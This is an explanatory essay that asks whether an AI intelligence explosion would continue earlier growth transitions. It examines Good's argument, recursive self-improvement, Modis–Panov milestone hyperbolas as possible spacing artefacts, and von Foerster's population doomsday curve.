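# Does an intelligence explosion fit the pattern of earlier growth transitions?

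## What is being compared, and what would count as a match?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical rapid rise in machine intelligence that would happen if AI systems designed better AI systems, which designed better ones in turn. The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the term in 1965. A growth transition is a change after which some quantity, such as population, economic output or energy use, grows markedly faster than before. Later writers count the origin of life, the invention of farming and the industrial revolution as growth transitions, and say that AI that improves AI would be the next one.

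Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, claims that a "technological singularity", a period in which major breakthroughs arrive within very short times, would continue a rise in complexity and capability that has been accelerating since evolution began. Erden also proposes that the two share a cause, since both organisms and inventors gain new abilities by reusing and recombining parts that already work. An older version of the claim appears in *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI* (2007), which lists the great revolutions of human history at intervals that halve each time, converging on a date Ω, and raises the question of whether self-improving machines will start the next one.

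### Good's argument and the meaning of self-improvement

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, needed only a few steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. Those machines could do the same, and from then on ultraintelligent machines would design all their successors.
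5. An intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

The last step of the argument does not follow from the one before it. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 50% better than itself, the successor manages an improvement of 25%, the next one 12.5%, and so on, with the gain halving each time. Every machine in this endless series designs a better one, as the argument requires, but none reaches 2.4 times the ability of the first. An explosion needs a further premise about how large the gains are and how long each round takes. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes the same objection with economic models, in which the explosion may not follow if new ideas become harder to find or if the loop runs short of an input such as human labour, computing power or data.

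The philosopher David Chalmers later restated the argument in a form that makes the gap easier to see. GreaterWrong's *intelligence explosion* reproduces his version, which has three steps: there will be AI; if there is AI, there will soon be AI+ (more intelligent than humans); and if there is AI+, there will soon be AI++ (more intelligent by a wide margin). Each step is qualified by "absent defeaters", which roughly means "unless something prevents it". Someone who expects superhuman AI but doubts the explosion is denying the step from AI+ to AI++.

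The loop is usually called recursive self-improvement, or RSI, though Cunningham and colleagues note that people use the term inconsistently. In the broad sense, RSI is any process in which AI helps to produce better AI, which then helps to produce the next, even if human researchers still do most of the work. An engineer who has a model write part of the training code for its successor is taking part in RSI of this kind. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses the term in this broad sense and includes even loops whose gains quickly die out. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a distributed arrangement of AI agents, humans, automated evaluators and computing infrastructure, and *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) treats RSI as a property of a whole research system rather than of a single agent. The popular picture of one program rewriting its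 own code is therefore a poor guide to RSI in this sense.

In the narrow sense, the process is fully automated, with AI systems choosing the experiments, running them, judging the results and building the successor. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a study of how AI might pass from human-level to far superhuman ability, describes this case as having the most explosive potential, particularly if the systems can improve themselves across a wide range of capabilities.

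Broad RSI is too common to prove much by itself. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that better computer chips power the tools engineers use to design better chips. Yet chips have not led to an intelligence explosion in Good's sense. Chan and colleagues suggest that AI may differ in the share of the work it would come to do in producing its own next generation.

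*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) is more sceptical, and compares AI progress to research on the origin of life, one of the transitions in the series. Scientists have tried for seventy years to make self-replicating life from ordinary chemistry. They have made substantial progress on particular components but still have no self-sustaining whole. The paper argues that improving AI components under human direction is just as far from a self-sustaining process. The distinction is fair, but a self-sustaining process can still involve people. Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration as the case where AI systems are enough to speed up progress without any growth in outside inputs, including human labour. Under this definition, human researchers can still contribute as long as their number stays fixed.

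Writers also disagree about how much acceleration counts as an "explosion". Chan and colleagues use the word for a dramatic AI-driven speed-up that compresses years of advances into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues reserve it for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. A tenfold speed-up that then held steady would meet only the first definition.

### Exponential, super-exponential and hyperbolic growth

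Growth is exponential when the percentage rate stays the same. A savings account at a fixed interest rate grows this way, and so does anything with a constant doubling time. Growth is super-exponential when the percentage rate keeps rising. Hyperbolic growth is an extreme kind of super-exponential growth, with the form C/(t* − t), where C is a constant and t* is a date. As t approaches t*, the denominator shrinks towards zero and the quantity grows without limit.

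In each column below, a quantity starts at 100 and initially grows at 10% a year, compounded continuously. The columns differ only in what happens to the growth rate afterwards.

| Year | Exponential: rate stays at 10% | Super-exponential: rate rises by one percentage point a year | Hyperbolic: 1,000/(10 − t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 165 | 187 | 200 |
| 8 | 223 | 306 | 500 |
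| 9 | 246 | 369 | 1,000 |
| 9.9 | 269 | 439 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 272 | 448 | no finite value |
| 20 | 739 | 5,460 | equation no longer applies |

The hyperbolic quantity takes five years to double, then two and a half, then one and a quarter, so infinitely many doublings fit in before year 10. Revolutions whose intervals keep halving have the same structure, with Ω in place of t*. Mathematicians call such a date a finite-time singularity. A population or an energy supply cannot become infinite, so the equation must stop describing it by that date, though it can still describe the earlier years well.

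The growth rate in the middle column rises every year, but the curve never reaches a singularity. A rising percentage growth rate in real data is therefore not enough to show that a curve is hyperbolic. That also depends on other conditions, especially how fast the generation time (the time for one trip around the feedback loop) shrinks.

The choice of measure can also change whether growth looks linear or exponential. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the example of chess programs, whose ratings on the standard Elo scale have risen roughly linearly. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, so the same programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. There is no agreed scale for intelligence in general, so a claim that AI "is growing exponentially" is incomplete without a measure.

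### Entropy, usable energy and complexity

Some versions of the claim rest on physics, particularly thermodynamics, rather than on curves. Entropy is roughly a measure of how many ways the parts of a system could be arranged. *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2024) gives the example of a room, where few arrangements of books, clothes and furniture count as tidy and many count as messy, so a messy room has higher entropy. Under the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of an isolated system, one that exchanges neither energy nor matter with its surroundings, never falls.

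As entropy rises, energy becomes less useful, though the total amount stays the same. A pot of boiling water in a cold kitchen could drive a small engine while heat flows from the pot to the air. Once the pot and the air reach the same temperature, the energy is still in the room but can no longer drive anything. Free energy is the part of a system's energy that can still do work. Entropy production is the rate at which a process turns free energy into dispersed heat.

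A refrigerator lowers the entropy of its contents by cooling them, but it raises the entropy of the kitchen by more, so it obeys the second law. When heat flows at a steady temperature, the change in entropy is the heat divided by the absolute temperature. Suppose the refrigerator uses 40 joules of electricity to draw 100 joules of heat out of food at 4 °C (277 kelvin). The food loses about 0.36 joules per kelvin of entropy. The refrigerator has to release all 140 joules into a kitchen at 22 °C (295 kelvin), which gains about 0.47 joules per kelvin, so total entropy rises by about 0.11 joules per kelvin.

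A living cell maintains itself in the same way. It takes in food or sunlight to build and repair highly ordered molecules, and it gives off heat and waste. *Energy Flows in Low-entropy Complex Systems* (Chaisson, 2015) estimates that an average adult eats about 2,800 kilocalories of well-ordered food a day and radiates an equivalent amount of energy as disorganised body heat. Chaisson calls such systems "islands of order" in a sea of disorder. The second law allows these systems to exist, but whether it makes them likely, or makes them grow faster, is a separate and much more contentious question.

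Complexity is harder to define than any of this, and Modis cites a list of 31 definitions. Part of the difficulty is that complexity differs from both order and disorder. When someone stirs cream into coffee, entropy rises throughout. The cup is easy to describe at the start, when the cream sits on top of the coffee, and at the end, when the two are fully mixed. It takes longest to describe in between, when the cream forms swirls.

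Counting parts does not settle how to measure complexity either. Chaisson notes that the human genome has 3.2 billion base pairs (the units of the genetic code), while the lungfish genome has about 133 billion, and that humans have about 22,300 genes, while apples have 57,000. Chaisson instead proposes energy rate density, the power flowing through a system divided by its mass. Modis treats complexity as the rate at which entropy grows. Sophisticated machines are among the most complex things known on Chaisson's measure, whereas Modis concludes that complexity has peaked and is about to decline. The claim that AI continues the rise of complexity cannot be tested without specifying which measure is used.

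### Three kinds of match

Arguments that AI "fits the pattern" tend to run together three different kinds of match.

One kind of match is between curves, where AI progress and the earlier transitions follow the same mathematical shape. This kind is the easiest to find and the least informative. Bacteria in fresh broth and money in a savings account both grow exponentially for a while, but that doesn't show they have anything else in common. Several curves can also fit the same record. Modis fitted an exponential and an S-curve, which rises steeply and then levels off, to the same 27 historical milestones. The two fitted about equally well except at the most recent point, where the exponential was too high, yet they imply very different futures.

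A match could also be physical, meaning that each earlier transition increased energy use or entropy production and AI does too. Chaisson's work, which applies a single measure to stars, organisms and societies, is the most developed attempt to find such a signature. Ordinary instruments can measure this kind of signature. But a rack of servers training a model turns usable energy into heat at the same rate as a set of electric heaters drawing the same power, so the signature alone cannot show that anything is improving itself.

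The most demanding kind of match is a shared causal mechanism, in which the same kind of feedback drives growth each time. Examples are Erden's proposal about reusing and recombining parts, and the parallel *From AGI to ASI* draws between AI changing its own code and genetic evolution. A shared mechanism would be a reason to expect AI to behave as earlier transitions did, but it would not determine the shape of the growth curve. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, existing technology helps produce new technology, but Cunningham and colleagues report that this feedback has been well below the strength needed for acceleration. Steady progress in those industries has taken ever more research effort.

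### Three rival trajectories

Suppose that AI does begin to speed up its own development. There are then three broad courses that progress could take.

The percentage rate of growth could keep rising for as long as anyone can observe it. This requires a 1% rise in the level of the technology to raise the flow of new improvements by more than 1%, with human labour and other outside inputs held constant. Hyperbolic growth is the best-known case.

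Progress could instead step up to a faster but steady exponential. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes how this might happen. Automation shortens the generation time as machines take over work from humans, and growth is super-exponential while the generation time keeps falling. It eventually stops falling, because some stages of building an AI system take a minimum amount of time however clever the builder is. If each generation still adds the same percentage, growth then settles at a constant rate far above the old one.

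The speed-up could also be a burst that levels off, either because ability approaches a ceiling or because a scarce input slows the feedback loop. Cunningham and colleagues allow for such bursts because the strength of the feedback can change. Modis expects levelling-off across human history as a whole, with the next two great milestones around 2033 and 2078 rather than ever closer together.

These courses look alike at the start. Suppose a measure of AI ability takes twelve months to double, then six, then three. If acceleration continues, the next doubling takes six weeks and the one after that three. After a step up, each later doubling also takes three months. In a burst, the doublings slow down again and eventually stop. The three cases can be told apart only by how the growth rate behaves after the first twenty-one months. One course can also follow another. *The Dynamics of Intelligence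 Explosions* describes a possible explosion that climbs super-exponentially, runs for a time at a faster exponential rate and ends on a plateau.

A lasting step up in growth would be enough to make AI a growth transition like farming or industry, in the sense defined above. A short burst would be a doubtful case. The stronger claim, that growth transitions form a series approaching a singularity, requires acceleration that continues. In practice, though, the speed of progress can matter more than the shape of the curve. If AI made research run ten times faster without changing the type of curve, the world would still get a decade of progress every year.

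## Do the milestones of cosmic, biological and human history lie on one accelerating curve?

The longest proposed record of accelerating transitions is a list of milestones. The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis published one in 2002 that runs from the Big Bang to the Internet. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil made it famous by charting it in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, under the heading "Countdown to Singularity". Alexander Panov, a physicist in Moscow, compiled a separate list at about the same time. On both lists, the gaps between milestones shrink from billions of years to decades.

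### How the lists were made

*Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (Modis, 2002) collected 302 dates from 13 sources. These included Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, which scales the history of the universe to one year, timelines from a museum and an encyclopedia, and a set from the biochemist and Nobel laureate Paul Boyer. Modis sorted the dates into time buckets that grow longer towards the past, each chosen to contain one cluster of dates, and took the peaks of the clusters as 28 "canonical" milestones. Modis warns that single events can look misdated because the milestone dates represent clusters. For example, the asteroid that wiped out the dinosaurs 66 million years ago belongs to a milestone dated to 54.6 million years ago.

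The sources were less independent than their number suggests. Modis admitted in *The Singularity Myth* (2006) that he had supplied the dates for Boyer's set himself, that another set consisted of his own guesses, and that the remaining twelve sets had heavily influenced both. One source was a biology professor's assignment for a class. Modis also complained that Kurzweil had claimed 15 independent sources by counting the average of the earlier sets as another set.

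Panov's list has 20 entries, which he called biospheric revolutions or phase transitions. It starts with the origin of life 4 billion years ago and ends with the collapse of the communist bloc in 1991. The entries in between include the rise of oxygen, the Cambrian explosion of animal life, the first stone tools, farming, the first states, printing and steam power.

Neither list includes growth rates, so both men calculated a rate from the gaps between milestones. Panov divided one by the gap, so if the next milestone comes 100 years later, the rate is 0.01 milestones a year. Modis defined the importance of a milestone as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one, and assumed that all milestones are equally important. The complexity each milestone adds is then proportional to one divided by the gap, which is Panov's rate.

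The assumption of equal importance has odd results. On Modis's list, the first multicellular life came 570 million years before the next milestone, while the cluster containing the transistor, nuclear energy and the structure of DNA came 45 years before the Internet. By his formula, the twentieth-century cluster therefore added nearly 13 million times as much complexity as multicellular life did. Someone who finds that absurd has no reason to treat the gaps as a measure of complexity, though the gaps could still measure how often notable things happen.

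### From gaps to a hyperbola

Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, fitted a curve to both lists. He took the 27 milestones that Kurzweil had charted (Modis's list without the Big Bang), turned the gaps between them into rates as Panov had done, and searched for the singularity date that best fitted the equation y = C/(t* − t)^β. Here y is the number of milestones per year, t is the calendar year and t* is the singularity date. When the exponent β equals 1, the equation describes a hyperbola.

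| | Modis–Kurzweil list | Panov's list |
|---|---|---|
| Constant C | 2.054 | 1.886 |
| Exponent β | 1.003 | 1.01 |
| Singularity date t* | 2029 | 2027 |
| R² | 0.9989 | 0.9991 |

R² is the share of the variation that the curve accounts for, so a value of 1 would be a perfect fit. With the exponent rounded to 1, the first list gives y = 2.054/(2029 − t). In 1829, 200 years before the singularity date, the equation gives about one milestone a century. In 29 CE it gives about one every thousand years, and 2 million years ago about one every million years.

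Kurzweil called this pattern exponential, but the doubling time of the fitted rate is not constant. The rate doubles over the hundred years from 1829 to 1929, then again in fifty years and again in twenty-five.

The confusion is partly about the horizontal axis. Modis plotted complexity against the number of the milestone (first, second, third) instead of its date. An exponential fits well on that axis, with each milestone adding about 2.13 times as much complexity as the one before, but the same curve is a hyperbola when plotted against calendar time. This is because each gap between milestones is 2.13 times shorter than the last, and an endless series of such gaps adds up to a finite time. Modis's exponential fit put the next milestone 13.4 years away, the following one 6.3 years after that, and the third 3.0 years later, with all future milestones falling within less than 26 years.

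An R² of 0.999 is much easier to reach here than it would be for the height of a falling ball, because the equation is fitted to the logarithms of the rates, and the rates on the Modis–Kurzweil list differ by a factor of more than 100 million from first to last. Large errors therefore barely lower R². For example, the equation puts the gap after the first stone tools at 1.07 million years, whereas the list has 1.65 million. If the equation were off by a factor of two for every rate, too high for half of them and too low for the rest, R² would still be about 0.98. Modis had already criticised Kurzweil for displaying R² as a mark of quality, since it cannot show that a given curve is the right one.

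Billions of years of history also don't help to fix the date of the singularity. Moving it from 2029 to 2129 changes its distance from the origin of farming by less than 1%, and from anything older by even less. The estimated date therefore depends almost entirely on a handful of milestones since the Renaissance.

### What even spacing on a logarithmic scale produces

Suppose that someone compiles a list in year P, and picks milestones so that each lies α times closer to P than the one before. On a timeline marked 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 years ago, such milestones are evenly spaced. Take one that lies x years before P:

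1. The next milestone lies x/α years before P.
2. The gap between them is x − x/α, which equals x(α − 1)/α.
3. The rate is one divided by the gap, which is α/(α − 1) divided by x.
4. Since x is P − t, the rate is C/(P − t), with C = α/(α − 1).

This is Korotayev's equation, with the singularity in the year of compilation. The derivation uses nothing about the events except their spacing. With α = 2 and a list compiled in 2000, the numbers come out like this:

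| Years before 2000 | Gap to next milestone (years) | Milestones per year | Rate × years before 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,400 | 3,200 | 0.0003125 | 2 |
| 3,200 | 1,600 | 0.000625 | 2 |
| 1,600 | 800 | 0.00125 | 2 |
| 800 | 400 | 0.0025 | 2 |
| 400 | 200 | 0.005 | 2 |
| 200 | 100 | 0.01 | 2 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.02 | 2 |

The last column is constant, so the rates lie exactly on 2/(2000 − t), with an exponent of 1 and an R² of 1. The singularity falls in the year from which the list is spaced, so a scholar who made such a list in 1600 would have found a singularity in 1600.

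The real lists roughly follow this pattern. On the Modis–Kurzweil list, the time remaining until 2029 shrinks by an average factor of about 2.1 from each milestone to the next, for which the formula gives C = 1.9. Korotayev's fit gave 2.05. Panov described his milestones as a geometric progression with α = 2.67, which gives C = 1.6. The constant fitted to his list is 1.886, but the exponent of 1.01 effectively lowers it to about 1.6 for events a million years ago. On this account, C reflects how finely the compiler divided the past.

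Modis's method may itself have made the spacing of his milestones more regular. If the buckets lengthen by a steady factor and each contributes one milestone, the milestones will be roughly that factor apart. Modis replies that the clusters were visible in the data before he chose the buckets. That may be true, but his choice of buckets still determined which dates counted as one event.

The fits give 2027 and 2029, rather than a date around 2000 when both men were working, because long gaps at the end of a list push the best-fitting date into the future. Nobody can keep halving the gaps up to the present, since they would soon have to find a world-changing event every few months. Modis, for example, has 45 years between the transistor cluster and the Internet. If the gaps were halving toward a singularity in 2000, a milestone 50 years before that date would be followed by the next one after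 only 25 years.

Critics published versions of this objection soon after Kurzweil's book. The blog post *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006) gives essentially the derivation above, in which regular spacing on a logarithmic timeline makes the time to the next event proportional to the time before the present. A straight line fitted to Modis's data on ordinary axes had an R² of 0.7. Technology Liberation Front's *A Cute Gimmick* (2006) objected that straight lines are easy to get when both axes are logarithmic. The writer Kevin Kelly argued on his site The Technium that any such chart will show a singularity at "now". This holds for charts that count time backwards from the present, as Kurzweil's did, but not for all charts.

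Washington Monthly's *the singularity* (2005) extended Kurzweil's chart to the present and concluded that the singularity should already be imminent. According to Technology Liberation Front, the extension implied a major innovation about once a week by early 2006. Kurzweil replied by email that extending a chart with two logarithmic axes is not valid. That would explain the implausible result, but it would also mean the chart is not evidence of what comes next.

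### Why compilers might space events this way

The most obvious reason is recency bias. The *Special Present* post imagines a list maker in 1600 who finds as many momentous events in the previous hundred years as people today find in the twentieth century. A modern list maker groups all of those earlier events under "the Reformation", but lists radio, flight, nuclear weapons, transistors and the Internet separately.

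*New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* proposes a general rule for such forgetting. People and societies may give equal amounts of memory to stretches of time that keep doubling in length, as in the worked example with α = 2. Events from two to four lifetimes ago would then get about as much room as events from four to eight lifetimes ago. *2006* repeats the suggestion alongside its own list, which converges on about 2040. That list places the invention of writing 64 lifetimes before that date and the first book printing, in China, 16 lifetimes before it. The suggested memory rule is a good reason to distrust the pattern in the list.

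Modis also raises this worry in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025). He recalls someone telling him that Facebook was as important as the Internet, and wonders whether people will have heard of either in a thousand years. He answers that people remember the most important milestones over time, and that his forecasts depend mostly on the six since the Renaissance, a period too short for anyone to have forgotten the greatest ones.

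That deals with forgetting, but a compiler can also count too many recent milestones. Modis's 2025 list combines the Renaissance, printing, the scientific method, gunpowder and the discovery of the New World into one milestone, but has four for the period since about 1900. Future historians might keep all four or merge them into a single "electronic revolution", in which case the recent acceleration would largely disappear.

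The physical record could also introduce a bias. Rocks, bones and tools from recent times survive better, so specialists can divide those times more finely. Most of Panov's list follows the boundaries of geological eras and archaeological periods.

### Does it help that the two lists share no sources?

Korotayev writes that he had many complaints about how Panov and Modis chose, described and dated their milestones, and that he took their work seriously only after the two lists gave nearly the same equation. Panov and Modis did not know of each other's projects. Modis used Western works published in English. Of the 30 references in the version of Panov's list that Korotayev analysed, 18 are Russian works published in Russia, 9 are translations into Russian and 3 are in English. No source appears in both bibliographies.

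The events also differ. Only the origin of life has roughly the same name and date on both lists. Modis lists ten milestones between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, and Panov lists seven. Korotayev himself calls the correlation between the two sets "really weak".

This answers some of the charges, since Panov did not copy Modis and one person's taste in milestones cannot explain two lists. But the spacing artefact doesn't need shared sources. Two people who live at about the same time, and who want to cover billions of years and finish near the present, will get similar hyperbolas even from entirely different books. They will also get similar hyperbolas if history really has accelerated hyperbolically. The agreement is therefore about equally likely under both explanations and does little to tell them apart.

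The mismatch between the two lists of events counts against a real series of transitions. If life and humanity passed through some twenty distinct jumps, two careful compilers should have found mostly the same ones. Korotayev could reply that each compiler sampled different events from the same accelerating stream. That is possible, but it would mean giving up the claim that these particular milestones are special.

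A better test would compare lists of milestones compiled at different times, because the date of a real singularity would stay the same, while that of an artefact would get later with newer lists. There is little evidence of this kind. Korotayev mentions that in 1909 the historian Henry Adams calculated singularities from human history and got 1921 by one method and 2025 by another, which gives each side some support.

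Korotayev also reports a check by Alexey Fomin, who found that the human population grew by a factor of about 2.5 to 2.8 between successive revolutions on Panov's list, close to the factor of 2.67 by which the gaps shrink. Until the early 1970s, world population followed a hyperbola heading for infinity in about 2027, a pattern Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues had found in 1960. Any list whose milestones draw closer to that date by a factor of 2.67 will show population growing by the same factor between them, whatever the milestones are, so Fomin's result is not separate evidence for either the milestone curve or the population curve.

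The cosmic milestones fit a single accelerating curve least well. *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History* (Korotayev 2024) distinguishes two patterns, the first of which includes a slowdown in cosmic development lasting a few billion years. This fits the known history of the early universe, in which the first atomic nuclei formed within minutes, the first atoms after about 380,000 years and the first stars only after more than 100 million years. A list of milestones counted forwards from the Big Bang therefore shows deceleration. The single accelerating curve appears only if the compiler counts backwards from today and includes just two or three events from the first several billion years.

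### Singularity or turning point?

People who accept the hyperbola disagree about when it implies milestones would arrive infinitely fast. Panov took the limit of his geometric progression and got 2004, while Korotayev's fit to the same list gave 2027. In 2001, Sergey Grinchenko used another method and got 1981. The 1981 and 2004 dates have passed without this happening.

Grinchenko took 1981 as the start of a slowdown, and Korotayev interprets his own dates similarly. He sees no reason to expect an enormous acceleration of technology around 2029. He thinks the singularity lies near an inflection point, where growth stops speeding up and starts slowing down, and that this turn came some decades before the calculated date. He models this on world population, which stopped following its hyperbolic curve in the early 1970s instead of becoming infinite.

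David LePoire, another writer on big history, expects a similar turn. He points to more expensive energy, limited natural resources, fewer fundamental discoveries in physics and the need to spend on the environment. He expects change to continue, because half of the discoveries are still to come at the inflection point of an S-shaped learning curve. He counts three major phases so far (life, humans and technological civilisation) and suggests three more, the next of which would join humans with advanced biotechnology and computers. *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity* also predicts that slower change would put less stress on organisations and individuals.

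The milestones cannot settle the shape of the curve. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* points out that Modis's data could be the first half of an S-curve or a sequence ending in a singularity. In 2002 Modis gave the S-curve a confidence level of 70%, against 30% for the exponential, and put the moment of fastest growth around 1990. Four years later he wrote that the uncertainties were too large to take these fits seriously, and rested his case on the principle that all natural growth eventually levels off. That principle may be right, but it doesn't tell us when growth will level off. Evidence that growth began to slow in the 1970s or 1990s has to come from quantities measured over those decades, such as population.

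### AI as the fourteenth milestone

Modis's 2025 paper adds AI to the series. It drops everything before the domestication of fire 700,000 years ago and draws 128 events from Sagan, Boyer, one of Modis's earlier lists, ChatGPT and a few scientists he consulted. These events give 14 milestones, the last of which is AI, dated to 2023.

AI's date matters because it tests the earlier forecasts. Modis's original S-curve put the next milestone after the Internet (1995) in 2033, so by his reckoning AI came ten years early. Korotayev's hyperbola puts it about 17 years after the Internet, which makes AI more than a decade late. AI would fit the hyperbola if it were dated to 2012, when deep learning began to win image-recognition contests. Modis dates a milestone to when society begins to feel its impact, which is sensible but leaves a lot of room for judgement.

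He then fits a bell-shaped curve, the growth rate of an S-curve, to the complexity added by each milestone. The fit puts the next comparable milestone in 2050 or 2052 and the one after that in 2085 or 2092, depending on whether he uses all 128 events or only the 56 that appear more than once in his sources. He suggests that the next milestone could combine advances in bioengineering, neuroscience, nanotechnology and quantum computing. It should add less complexity than AI but more than the cluster of nuclear energy, DNA and the transistor.

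None of this decline appears in the data. Modis can calculate a value for a milestone only when he knows the date of the next one, so he has values for 13 milestones and none yet for AI. The fitted peak falls at milestone number 13.75. In 2002 he had 27 values, and the peak fell at 27.89. Both times the curve turned down just after the last data point, and the estimated date of the peak moved from about 1990 to the present day. Modis calls the decline a direct consequence of choosing an S-curve to describe the accumulation.

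The 2025 paper also differs from Modis's 2002 work on what is supposed to decline. Each number in the forecast is one divided by the gap in years to the next milestone, so AI's predicted value of 0.0350 means a gap of 28.6 years. In 2002 Modis treated such numbers as increases in complexity, so a fall in them meant that complexity would keep growing, only more slowly. The 2025 paper still introduces them as increases but concludes that complexity itself is about to fall, which does not follow, because smaller increases still add to complexity.

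### Complexity as the derivative of entropy

The step from slower growth to actual decline depends on a relation between complexity and entropy. Modis defines entropy as information content and complexity as the capacity to incorporate information, and concludes that complexity is the rate at which entropy changes over time (C ≅ dS/dt). If entropy follows an S-curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly again towards a maximum, complexity must rise and fall in a bell shape. The sum of the milestone values then represents entropy, and each value represents the complexity of its time.

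His clearest example is a six-sided die thrown for centuries. As its corners wear down, the die can also come to rest on a rounded corner, which adds a seventh outcome and makes the die harder to describe. With more wear it becomes a sphere, which is simple again. Here complexity does rise and then fall while entropy keeps growing, as in a cup of coffee while the cream mixes in.

Modis treats complexity as the rate of change of entropy. He admits that this relation gives the wrong result for a system at equilibrium, where entropy no longer changes and complexity would therefore be zero. He answers that the complexity of such systems is at least very small, and keeps the relation as a qualitative guide. But the relation also fails away from equilibrium. An encyclopedia produces almost no entropy on a shelf and a great deal when it burns, so the relation implies that it is more complex while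 burning.

A more basic problem with applying the relation to the milestones is that the fit uses no measurement of entropy. Modis adds up the inverses of the gaps between historical events and treats the total as if it behaved like entropy. Any list of events with shrinking gaps would give a similar total, including the evenly spaced list in the worked example.

The newest version of the argument, in Modis's *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (2026), is more cautious. Modis calls the milestone method a heuristic and says the entropy relation "cannot be rigorously generalized in all cases". He still forecasts a cluster of milestones around 2050, but leaves open whether the acceleration will continue, level off or reverse.

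## Did population and economic output accelerate in the same way?

Population and economic output can in principle be counted, whereas milestone lists depend on what their compilers chose to include. Scholars have estimated both quantities going back more than ten thousand years, and both have grown much faster in recent centuries than in antiquity. Scholars disagree about whether growth sped up smoothly or in a few jumps, and whether it is still speeding up.

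### A date for infinite population

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted one equation to them:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that the curve is almost exactly a hyperbola, and it differs from the estimates by about 7% on average. It reaches infinity at 2026.87, which is Friday 13 November 2026, with a margin of error of 5.5 years either way. The University of Illinois Alumni Association's *Ingenious* (2020) says that this date is also Heinz von Foerster's birthday and calls the formula tongue-in-cheek.

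The forecast held only if population kept growing as it had for two thousand years. Von Foerster and colleagues thought it might, because people communicate and can act as a coalition against nature, so each extra person may make life easier for the rest. Fruit flies in a milk bottle, by contrast, compete for food, so their population growth slows as the bottle fills. The researchers concluded that our great-great-grandchildren would be squeezed to death rather than starve, and they recommended an average family of just over two children.

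| Year | Population by the equation (billions) | Actual population (billions) | Growth rate by the equation (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 1.9 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 3.7 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 5.9 |
| 2022 | 37 | 8.0 | 20 |

The actual population growth rate peaked at about 2% a year in the late 1960s, dropped below the curve in the early 1970s, and has since fallen to 1% or less. Total population took longer to drop below the curve because it had been above it. Willms points out in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still above the curve in 1994, halfway to the predicted doomsday date.

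In early October 2026, the predicted doomsday is five weeks away and the world has a little over 8 billion people, while the equation gave about 205 billion for the start of the year. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the doomsday date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30, and that by 1960 the error was down to about ten years. These error estimates assume that the equation keeps holding. Population growth left the curve about a decade after publication, more than fifty years before the predicted doomsday, and the equation's close fit to earlier data did not show that this would happen.

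The curve also fails when extended backwards, because it puts the first human 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began.

### More people, more ideas

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed a mechanism that would produce such a curve. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, reviews this work and extends it. The mechanism is a loop:

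1. A larger population contains more people who come up with useful ideas. Everyone can use a better plough design at once, so each idea benefits the whole population.
2. Better technology gets more food out of the same land.
3. More food allows more children to survive. In a Malthusian economy (after Thomas Malthus), population grows until income per person is back at subsistence.
4. The larger population has more ideas, and the loop starts again.

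The feedback loop between population and technology implies hyperbolic growth in a simple model. Suppose technology A grows at a rate of gP, where P is population and g is a constant, and output is A × P^(2/3). The exponent is below 1 because land is fixed, so doubling the number of farmers less than doubles the food they produce. At subsistence, output per person stays constant, so P is proportional to A³. Population therefore grows three times as fast as technology, at a rate of 3gP. If a population of 100 million grows by 0.05% a year, it will grow by 0.5% a year when it reaches a billion.

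Kremer tested this on population estimates going back a million years. He modeled the growth rate as proportional to P^B, where P is population, B = 0 gives exponential growth and B = 1 gives the von Foerster curve. He estimated B at 1.03 and 1.22 in two versions of the regression.

But the loop does not have to produce a singularity. Kremer adapted an earlier model by the demographer Ronald Lee, in which growth rates depend on the logarithms of population and technology. Growth in Lee's model can also accelerate forever, but it never reaches infinity. Evidence that people and ideas reinforced each other is therefore not enough to show that growth was hyperbolic.

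The third link broke with the demographic transition, the shift from large families to small ones. As countries got richer, their people had fewer children instead of more. Roodman cites United Nations figures showing that worldwide fertility fell from 4.97 births per woman in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s. He adopts the economist Oded Galor's explanation that modern technology made education more valuable, so parents had fewer children and invested more in each. Inventions now mostly raise income per person. Machines that could do research might restore the feedback loop, because people can spend extra output on building machines even if they no longer spend it on having children.

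The link from research to new ideas is weaker, because ideas seem to be getting harder to find. Roodman argues that this alone would not stop acceleration. In his illustrative model, growth can still accelerate as long as a 1% rise in technology cuts the yield of research spending by less than 9%. Using American data for 1930–2015, he estimates that the cut is about 3%. But the model assumes that extra output leads to extra people, an assumption that the demographic transition undermined.

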